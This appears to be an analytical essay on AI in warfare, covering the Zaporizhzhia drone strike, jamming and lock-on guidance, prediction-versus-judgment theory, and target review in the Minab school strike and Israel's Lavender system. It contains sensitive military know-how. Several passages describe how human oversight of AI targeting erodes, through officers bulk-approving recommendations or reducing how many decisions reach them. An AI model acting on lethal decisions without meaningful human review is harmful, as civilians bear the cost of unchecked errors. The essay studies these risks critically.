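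CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the lethal decision lies in the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets, not in whatever flies to them. If an operator flies a drone by hand to a target that a program selected, the program may have made the more important choice. Armies have used software to propose targets in Gaza and Iran, where the main dispute is over how carefully people check its suggestions.

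### How jamming favours autonomy

A remotely steered drone needs one radio link for the operator's commands and another for the video it sends back. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies.

Jamming is usually worst near the target. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the operator's transmitter and an enemy jammer are equally powerful, a drone 9 kilometres from the operator and 1 kilometre from the jammer receives a jamming signal 81 times stronger than its commands. Buildings and hills also block the operator's signal as the drone descends. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause.

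Software that steers the drone on its final approach avoids much of this problem. The operator selects a target while the video is still clear, and the software then tracks it from image to image and steers towards it. Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that such software could fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At 20 metres a second, that takes 5 to 50 seconds. An army with this software often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, so it can hit four to nine times as many targets with the same number of drones.

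When jamming cuts the operator's video near the target, software can take over the final approach. Defenders can respond by jamming from farther away. If the video cuts out before the target comes into view, the operator can't lock on to it, and the software has to find and choose a target itself.

Both sides also get around jamming with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries commands and video without radio. The cable keeps a person in control, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. An army has a stronger reason to let software make the decisions when it wants to attack a city far behind the front, or to launch many drones with few operators.

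### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded near the station and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone, a Molniya. Operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software was supposed to pick the exact target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and never reached the tanks. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it struck a wall and scattered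 shrapnel.

Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, writes that the victims were running for shelter and that the developers had trained the drones on "fuel canisters", which is probably a looser description of the same tanks. None of these accounts suggests that the developers had trained the software to attack people.

The evidence for autonomy comes from Ukrainian officials and from experts who examined the wreckage. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas that would have let an operator steer them. In the wreckage, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. They also read unencrypted terrain images and code, which they said showed what objects the system could recognise and attack.

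Nvidia identified the computer from the newspaper's photographs. It denied selling the product in Russia but acknowledged that resellers stock it widely. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the published report does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. A drone without an antenna must fly by itself, but it could be flying to fixed coordinates rather than choosing its own target. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and outsiders have to rely on the investigators' reading of it.

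Accounts differ on what was new about the strike. The Insider quotes Bondar calling it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Experts cited in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) believe these were the first deaths Russia caused without a human in the loop. Moffett goes further, calling it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians anywhere. In 2021, a United Nations panel described a possible autonomous drone attack on retreating fighters in Libya but did not establish that anyone died.

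If the investigators are right, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon, because it chose its target after launch without further human action. People still decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and in that sense they remained in charge. But no operator was watching the flight, so nobody could notice the building or the people running and turn the drone away. The immediate cause of the three deaths was a navigation failure, so better target recognition would not have prevented them. The same failure could happen with an older guided missile.

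Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. A camera can recognise the shape of a fuel tank, but not whether the fuel inside is for an army or for families. People chose this category of target and the petrol station, and using software did not relieve them of responsibility.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is running its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths from the Crimean tests had been reported as of August.

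### Have drones revolutionised war?

Before drones reached their present numbers, scholars were sceptical that they had transformed war. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, a 2022 article by Antonio Calcara and four co-authors, argued that air warfare remains a contest between aircraft trying to escape detection and defenders trying to find them. It examined the wars in Libya and Syria and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, and concluded that drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare and needed support from other forces. It rejected the common claims that drones favour the attacker, help weak states catch up with strong ones and do away with close combat.

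The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that the way armies used cover, dispersed their troops and kept reserves mattered more than technology, which had changed war gradually. In Ukraine, the same new weapons had accompanied very different results. Ukrainian forces broke through quickly near Kharkiv in 2022, where the Russian defences were thin, while attackers struggled against deep, well-prepared defences elsewhere.

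Ukraine built at least five times as many drones in 2025 as in 2023. These differ from the weapons that dominated the earlier debate, many of which were large aircraft that an army expected to get back. First-person-view (FPV) drones are cheap enough to lose, so it matters less that jammers and guns stop most of them. An attacker who loses eight and destroys a tank with the ninth has still spent less than the tank was worth.

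Drones have changed how armies fight near the front. By September 2026, the zone in which they could hit almost anything that moved had reached 20 kilometres, according to the Ukrainian military spokesperson Viktor Trehubov, cited by Rushton. Russia had largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults. Armies can no longer safely drive trucks to their own front line, so Biddle's description of gradual change, which was reasonable in 2023, is now harder to defend.

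Other parts of the sceptics' case have held up better. Drones seem to help defenders at least as much as attackers, because troops must move to advance and drones easily find moving troops. The contest between hiding and finding also continues. Jammers led to lock-on software, and Russian drones stopped the robots near Lyman. Ukraine's surprise advance into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 supports Biddle's argument, because it broke through a weak defence even though drones were already common in the war.

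It is less clear whether drones help weak states catch up. They have helped Ukraine hold off a much larger army. But Ukraine has an industry that can build millions of drones and European money to pay for many of them, and most weak states have neither. Russia has also copied Ukraine's methods. In mid-2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, claimed an advantage over Russia of only 1.5 to 1 in FPV drones.

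The answer also depends on what counts as a revolution. Rossiter and Layton (2024), in *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, point out that scholars have no agreed threshold. They note that Napoleon's army owed its success more to organisation, morale and command than to better technology. When they wrote, they considered the revolutionary potential of robots largely unrealised. Drones now seem to have revolutionised tactics near the front without giving either army a way to win the war.

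### The people in a drone army

Drone forces need many people. *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops* (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026) reports Brovdi's estimate that Russia had 100,000 people in drone units on 1 April 2026 and 114,000 by early May, and might have 168,000 by the end of the year. If the reported figure of 301,000 FPV launches in June is right, a force of 114,000 launched fewer than three FPV drones per person that month. Many of these people do other work, such as flying reconnaissance drones, preparing explosives, repairing equipment or training recruits.

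Russia's new military branch for drones aims to recruit nearly 79,000 people by 2026, according to Parfonov (2026) in *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization*. This target is smaller than Brovdi's figure, but it may cover only part of the force that Brovdi was counting. Russia is looking for students, veterans and civilians with technical skills, and the branch also needs people to develop and buy equipment.

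Drone operators depend on factory workers and suppliers, many of them abroad. According to Ukrainian authorities cited by The Insider, about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. A customs decision in another country can therefore weaken even a drone force that has enough operators.

Officials also influence what the drones attack. Ukrainian units earn points for strikes and exchange them for new drones and other equipment. Officials set how many points a soldier or a vehicle is worth, which gives crews a reason to prefer one target over another. Software can record the strikes and add up the points, but officials decide what Ukraine most needs to destroy.

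Infantry still have to hold ground. Drones can make it deadly to approach a trench, but they have limited batteries, need crews nearby and cannot easily search a cellar or guard prisoners. Even the growth in robot missions reflects how many people remain at the front. By early September 2026, Ukraine's ground robots had made 112,000 supply and evacuation trips that year, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026*, largely because soldiers in forward positions needed supplies or were wounded.

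## Does better machine prediction make human judgment in war matter less?

Drone forces still need many people, but software may soon do much of their work, such as steering aircraft and watching video. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made the main theoretical argument that people would matter more in war after such a change. They hold that even when machines can predict cheaply, people must still decide what the predictions are for.

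### The four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Suppose a commander is considering an air strike on a bridge. Satellite images of trucks near the bridge are data. An estimate that the trucks are 80 percent likely to carry ammunition is a prediction, because it fills in something the images do not show. Judgment is deciding whether destroying the ammunition is worth losing a bridge that civilians use and the commander's own army may need next month. The strike is the action, and it produces new data. Soldiers call roughly the same cycle the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

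In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) uses "prediction" to cover recognising objects in images, translating text and generating text, as well as forecasting. It does not cover people's preferences. In Lindsay's example, a program can give the probability of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they dislike carrying one.

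The economic part of the argument concerns complements, goods that people use together. If bread becomes cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier paper for the Brookings Institution, applies this to AI. As the cost of prediction falls, armies will make many more predictions. Each one needs data to support it and a judgment about what to do with it, so data and judgment become more valuable. Something similar happened with guided weapons, which let armies fight with smaller forces but required larger headquarters and better-educated staff.

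Goldfarb and Lindsay call the overall effect of machine prediction on decision-making "indeterminate", since an army can make more predictions without performing better. OODA Loop, a trade website, reprints the passage.

### Which military tasks suit machines

According to the 2020 paper, the prospects for automating a task depend on whether there is plenty of good data and whether people can state clearly what they want.

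| Data | Judgment | Expected result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Clear | Software can do the task | Logistics and administration |
| Sparse | Clear | Automation is tempting but risky | Targeting |
| Plentiful | Difficult | People and software work together | Intelligence and planning |
| Sparse | Difficult | People have the advantage | Strategy and command |

In an example from Georgia Tech research, the mining company Rio Tinto runs self-driving trucks on well-mapped routes with predictable traffic. People rarely have to step in unless something blocks the road. Conditions at a supply depot in peacetime are similar.

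A targeting system has a clear goal, to hit enemy vehicles and nothing else, but its training data may include few examples of the decoys, wrecks and ambulances it will encounter. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel on the American missile shield known as Star Wars over similar problems. The shield's software would have had to tell warheads from decoys that nobody could describe before the battle, and nobody could have tested it under realistic conditions.

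Intelligence staffs have more video and intercepted messages than they can review. But what matters in that material changes with the mission, and someone has to notice when old data no longer apply.

In strategy, both the data and the judgments are poor. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* (The National Interest), Goldfarb and Lindsay recall that almost everyone overestimated Russia and underestimated Ukraine in 2022, even with the best data available. They blame Russia's intelligence failures mainly on its leaders' insularity, which better software would not have fixed.

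Lindsay also compares war with eight conditions under which machine learning works best, according to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include clear feedback, many past examples and a problem that changes slowly. War seems to meet only one of the eight at all easily, a tolerance for error, and even that is missing in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. If AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will also make the problem change faster and so undermine one of the conditions it needs.

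### What a mistaken strike costs

Better prediction still leaves people to decide how to weigh the benefit of a correct strike against the harm of a mistaken one. Suppose a correct strike has value B, a mistaken strike does harm C, and holding fire has value zero. If p is the probability that the target is correct, the expected value of striking is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive only when p is greater than C/(B + C).

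With B = 1 and C = 9, an officer should strike only if the target is more than 90 percent likely to be correct. If C is 1 instead, the threshold falls to 50 percent. If the software rates a building as 80 percent likely to be military, an officer who sets C at 9 would spare it, and one who sets C at 1 would bomb it.

Better software improves p but does not supply C. Suppose 80 of 100 buildings are military, and an old program can only give every building an 80 percent chance of being military. A new program gives 60 of them a 95 percent chance and the other 40 a 57.5 percent chance, and its ratings are accurate.

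| Cost of a mistake | Threshold | Strikes with the old program | Strikes with the new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 9 | 90% | None | 60, of which 3 are mistaken |
| C = 1 | 50% | 100, of which 20 are mistaken | 100, of which 20 are mistaken |

The new program lets the cautious army make 60 strikes where it previously made none. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find more generally that better prediction lets people make riskier decisions. The other army still bombs every building, because even the doubtful ones exceed its threshold, so the better program saves no civilian buildings. The two armies use identical software, but one makes 17 more mistaken strikes than the other solely because they put different values on a mistake.

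The example also exposes a weakness in the theory, because better prediction does not always make judgment more valuable. Perfect software would rate every building at either 0 or 100 percent. Both armies would then strike the same 80 buildings, and C would no longer matter. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, an economic model of choices between a risky action and a safe one, finds that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. In complex situations, the effect of better prediction on the value of judgment depends heavily on whether it makes full automation possible.

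Even with perfect prediction software, someone would still have to decide whether a barracks is worth bombing during ceasefire talks, or whether a power station that supplies both an army and a hospital counts as a correct target.

Someone other than the officer at the screen can also set C. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that when people can specify their judgment in advance, one decision at the top can govern many cases. A defence ministry could set C for a whole campaign and apply it to thousands of strikes. If cases vary too much for C to be set in advance, junior soldiers would have to make more of the judgments themselves. The theory implies that somebody has to judge, but it could be soldiers throughout an army or a single office in the capital.

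### How far prediction has moved

When Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote, the best-known successes of machine prediction were in tasks such as recognising images, translating texts and planning routes. Machines now also forecast political events nearly as well as experts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a comparison of AI bots with professional forecasters by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

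The best human forecasters are still slightly ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The choice of bot also matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so an army that bought an average bot would not get expert-level forecasts.

Other comparisons mostly agree. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, though the institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdraws a judgment made a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company, which is a reason for some caution. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human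 forecasts, dissents in *Not So Fast*. It has not found language models equal to its forecasters in client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also fairly points out that Metaculus asks only short-term questions.

These results weaken the argument that AI has too little data to predict political events well. Many of these events have few close precedents, yet the programs forecast them about as well as experienced people do. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argued that AI could not reliably help people make the predictions behind strategic decisions, a position that is now hard to defend.

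Forecasting is still easier in a tournament than in a war, because tournament questions are designed to have definite answers and forecasters seldom face an opponent who is trying to fool them in particular. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to change the problem once AI becomes good at solving it, by adopting new tactics, pursuing unexpected aims or feeding the software false data. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a translation from The Economist, also asks whether forecasting has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. It may be impossible, for example, to predict what an enemy leader will do before that leader has decided. If there are such limits, p will often stay well below 100 percent, and the value of C will still determine who gets bombed.

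### Can software supply the judgment too?

Language models are a problem for the other half of the theory. When asked how many soldiers a commander should risk to spare a village, a language model can give a number and several paragraphs of reasons. Software can also learn what a particular person wants. A program with a year's record of someone's habits could predict whether that person will take an umbrella, as well as whether it will rain. A model trained on a general's past decisions could estimate C in much the same way.

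Goldfarb and Lindsay's four-part framework does not require judgment to be human. They write that organic, organisational or technological components could all carry out the logic of a decision. Lindsay made the further claim in 2023 that judgment is "consummately human", and called general AI "still just science fiction". It would be difficult to write either phrase with the same confidence now. A year earlier, Lindsay had treated the question as more open, asking when people would automate judgment and whether some components of it would be difficult to automate.

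But a model that estimates C is predicting somebody's values, and someone has to choose whose. The general, the finance minister and the mayor of the village would all give different numbers. More data would make it clearer how far apart they are, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement. States do that by giving someone the authority to decide. A government could give that authority to a program, but doing so wouldn't show that the program's estimate was right.

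### The pressure of speed

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, expect governments at war to have little choice but to let machines act without waiting for human decisions. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." If an army waits for people to deliberate, its rival may fire first.

In another essay in the same series, Hill and Gerras explain how people could lose control without anyone deciding to remove them. Sensors and autonomous systems present officers with decisions faster than they can make them, and a backlog forms. Officers then clear it by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without proper checks, or changing the settings so that fewer decisions reach them. Each method lets the software decide more. For example, an officer who approves 50 strikes with one click has not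 considered the consequences of a mistake in any of them.

This mechanism is plausible when decisions must be made in seconds, as in missile defence. It applies less well to a decision to start a war, which leaders can often debate for weeks. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* similarly accepts that machines may come to lead at the tactical and operational levels but insists on human leadership in strategy. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that in combat a late human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors. If so, human judgment has to come earlier, from the people who design the system and set its limits.

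Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that speed will decide wars. They expect AI to make wars longer and less decisive, because enemies will adapt and armies will become harder to coordinate. The war in Ukraine, now in its fifth year, fits that expectation better than the idea that the side with faster machines will win quickly.

### "Should not" and "cannot"

Hill and Gerras also accuse defenders of human control of confusing the moral claim that armies should not let machines decide to kill with the technical claim that machines could not make such decisions well. People may believe the technical claim because they dislike the alternative. Hill and Gerras would test AI against human experts in simulated battles, and would accept that it cannot beat them only after sincere attempts had failed, probably for decades.

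Some claims about what AI cannot do have quickly become outdated. An article in Military Strategy Magazine reported that language models in Army War College experiments lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory, but acknowledged that the technology had already advanced.

Gerras and Hill open the series by disputing the idea that intuition gives experienced commanders an advantage. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that experts develop reliable intuition only in a predictable environment, with repeated practice and quick, clear feedback. War rarely provides any of these. They also cite Paul Meehl's research, in which even crude statistical formulas matched or beat the predictions of psychologists and other professionals. This is a serious objection to the claim that people have the advantage in strategy. The conditions that make a program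 unreliable may make a general unreliable too, and a table of their comparative advantages can obscure the possibility that both are bad at strategy.

The tests that Hill and Gerras propose would still require human judgment. To score a simulated battle, someone first has to decide how many dead civilians outweigh a captured town. A program might then beat every general on that score, but the score would reflect the values of the people who wrote it. Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a person using a decision aid, but its designers would have chosen to make it sensitive to that risk.

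### Will commanders keep their judgment?

The theory assumes that armies will have people with good judgment. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that relying on AI may erode that judgment. They start from what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what to do. Some of this ability is talent, but officers develop it through education, experience and practice in making their own decisions. An officer who mostly approves an AI's recommendations gets less of that practice.

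They identify three causes. The first is automation bias, which they support with research on how often people accept wrong recommendations. The second is what they call algorithmic monoculture. If commanders all rely on similar software, they share its blind spots, and fewer of them will notice a deception or a surprise. The third is "delegated infopolitik", their term for political choices that developers build into a system and commanders cannot see. For instance, a contractor could set the strike threshold at 50 percent, and an officer who saw only a list of proposed targets might never learn that anyone had chosen that figure. War on the Rocks describes a related danger in software that removes the alternatives and shows a commander one "best" target, which the commander can only approve or refuse.

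The economic argument has a gap, because better machine prediction can make human judgment more valuable without increasing the supply of it. An army may not notice a shortage of judgment in peacetime, when its software works well and few decisions have serious consequences. It also can't make up the shortage quickly, because the generals of the 2040s are junior officers now.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make officers record the reasoning behind their decisions, challenge the software's recommendations and practise without it. Armies could start to measure how fast judgment erodes by comparing officers who trained with such software and officers who trained without it, in exercises with the software turned off.

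### How much of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument survives

The distinction between prediction and judgment still holds. Goldfarb and Lindsay based it partly on what machines could not do, and language models have weakened that argument. A stronger argument is that people disagree about what a war is for and how much harm it justifies, and no prediction can settle those disagreements.

Their claim about data needs more revision. Forecasting programs now do well on events with few precedents, and some kinds of war produce plenty of data. Ukraine's videos of drone strikes, for instance, presumably give developers many training examples. Targeting may therefore become safer to automate than the 2020 table suggests, at least until the enemy changes its tactics.

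Their expectations about organisations and enemies have held up well in Ukraine, where the two sides keep adapting their jammers and drone software in response to each other and Russia keeps expanding its drone units.

AI may give more influence to the ministers who set the rules and the engineers who write the software, and less to the officers who approve strikes. The conclusion that AI makes people more important is therefore too broad. Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel, writes that what some call the first AI war has intensified the human responsibility to judge and restrain. Responsibility may have grown, but an army can hold officers responsible for strikes they never had time to assess.

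## Who decides when AI proposes the targets?

American forces have a rule that a person approves every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, repeated it on 11 March 2026, twelve days into the American and Israeli war on Iran. Cooper said that AI tools sifted the data in seconds, but humans would always decide what to shoot and when. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) included his remark in its report on a strike that had killed scores of children. That strike is the best documented test so far of whether people still decide when they approve targets at this pace.

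### From sensor data to an approved target

American forces plan strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme led from 2017 by Jack Shanahan, then an Air Force general. Officers call the sequence from finding a target to destroying it the kill chain. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* describes how the US military has kept renaming the steps in this sequence, from "Find, Fix, Fight, Finish" in the Second World War to the Air Force's find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

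With Maven, a target passes through roughly these stages:

1. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications supply data, which Maven combines with older records from military databases.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects of possible military interest. A language model, in this war Anthropic's Claude, scans and summarises relevant documents.
3. Maven proposes a target, gives its coordinates and ranks it by importance. It can also suggest munitions and work out the fuel required.
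4. Analysts check the target and legal advisers review it.
5. A commander approves it, usually a three-star general or admiral, or someone higher if the target is sensitive.
6. Aircraft, ships or ground launchers attack, and AI tools help to assess the damage.

People can stop a strike while analysts and lawyers are checking the target, or when it reaches the commander. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares the software to a food-delivery app because it recommends targets as the app recommends dishes, and a person chooses among them.

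Maven was less accurate than human analysts at identifying objects when the Pentagon last released figures. Air Force Times cites 2024 data in which Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for the analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software has presumably improved since then.

For a fixed site such as a naval base, however, image recognition matters less than the written record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. If an entry is wrong, Maven can process it correctly and still propose the wrong building. Analysts can catch such errors through target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind an entry, but American doctrine makes this step optional.

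### Targets proposed and targets struck

Accounts of the war's first day often mention 1,000 targets, but they disagree about what was counted. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, while RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* cites claims that American forces struck more than 1,000. If both are right, either commanders accepted nearly everything Maven proposed or, more plausibly, many of the targets they struck came from lists made before the war. The military has not said how many of Maven's proposals people rejected.

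The counts of targets struck are firmer. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, about 460 a day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House total of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures exclude Israel, which had made more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March.

### How long can a reviewer look?

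The defence analyst John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, puts the average in the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day. One person reviewing them one at a time, without sleep, would have 2.9 minutes for each. The Air Force wants to use AI to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave that person 3.6 seconds per target.

Arquilla calls even three minutes a terrible rush for the human in the loop, but armies have more than one reviewer. If R people work in parallel around the clock on N targets a day, each target can get 1,440 × R / N minutes of one person's attention.

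| Targets struck | One reviewer | 20 reviewers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 342 a day (average over 38 days) | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 500 a day | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 1.4 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

Twenty is a plausible size for such a team. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco found that about 20 people in an American corps could use Maven to do the targeting work that had occupied about 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The number of reviewers in the war on Iran is not public. Albergotti writes of thousands of people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs for target lists, but presumably few of them had the authority to approve a strike. The Washington Post's sources said that the volume of targets might have overwhelmed the analysts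 at Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, and that the military was bringing in more analysts.

The calculation also assumes that people review a target on the day they strike it. According to the Israeli army, the American and Israeli militaries spent thousands of hours preparing their target lists before the war. American reviewers would normally look at a planned target again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Three minutes is therefore not an estimate of how long anyone looked at a particular building. Reviewers have less time for targets that appear during the fighting, and the shortage would become severe at the rate the Air Force wants. Giving every target an hour of one person's attention would require 1,000 reviewers at work at any moment, and the software would no longer save much labour.

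### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, an American attack destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school had been calling parents to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak, a municipal worker, was waiting at the front door when the blast threw him backwards. He lost two sons, aged seven and eight. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were there.

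The best available death toll comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). More than 120 were reportedly children. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 dead, and later 168 children and 14 adults. An investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found in July that there was still no complete list of the dead.

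The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guards' naval base next door. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth in 2017. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

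Central Command officers used the DIA's old data to create the coordinates for the strike on the school, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports that the databases flagged intelligence on potential Iranian targets as severely out of date, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Harici adds that a target could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. It is not clear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting.

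### The American inquiry and the UN mission

Within two weeks, a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible. A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but Central Command kept it. By early July, nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that the DIA almost always conducts after a notable strike. One American official told CNN that the inquiry had replaced this review and was taking longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. Cohen's other sources said the Pentagon was limiting the damage to itself. In October, International Business Times UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) reported that senior officials intended to delay publication until after the November midterm elections at the earliest.

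President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose", but later doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

On 17 September, the UN mission reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. American officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information and meetings. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026). Human Rights Watch had made a similar criticism in March, based on the reported use of outdated intelligence (*Iran*, 2026).

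The mission also rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted the school building. The finding does not establish whether the people who chose the building knew it was a school, and the reporting on the database suggests they did not.

### Human negligence, or people and machine together?

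Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say missed changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database. AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake, because it can process far more material. A simple internet search would have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the site was probably already on a target list, whatever Maven did with it later. Moffett also notes that officials cited outdated data rather than a fault in the technology.

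Arquilla calls the strike a "man-machine failure". People were in the loop, but nobody took the time to check the old data against recent satellite images, which Arquilla attributes to the Air Force's obsession with a high tempo. An essay republished by Palestina Komitee makes the same point more sharply, blaming both the staff who left the database out of date and the developers whose fast software made that mistake deadly.

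Negligence better explains how the error arose. The entry had been wrong for about ten years, and officers working with paper maps could have bombed the same building. The reason nobody caught the error in time is less clear. Software that can handle 1,000 targets in a day makes it practical for commanders to demand 1,000, and a shorter list would have left analysts more time for each entry. But the missiles hit the school within hours of the first strikes, so a much smaller campaign might have included it too. Without the American report, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven proposed the school, only ranked it, or played no part.

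Minab is also a poor example of automation bias. If Cohen's sources are right, the commanders overrode a software warning that the data were old, and would have done better to trust it.

A shortage of skilled people probably contributed. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, but he also called targeting a moribund career field. It had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

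### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army's Lavender system raises the same question about people instead of buildings. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine, using interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, such as contacts and phone use, and rated other residents of Gaza by how closely they matched. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

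The officers said the army had checked a sample and found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 of them were not the militants the army was looking for. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, a single officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours. The sources also said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

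The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the army's own rules, and that it weighed the expected civilian harm of each strike against the military advantage.

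Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures. But the sources and the army agree that people approved the targets, and disagree only about how much those people did. If the officers' account is accurate, whoever approved a name did not decide whether that person was a militant, because confirming that someone is male is almost no evidence of that. The commanders who allowed the list to be used this way and set the limits on civilian deaths made decisions that covered thousands of cases at once.

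### Experiments on automation bias

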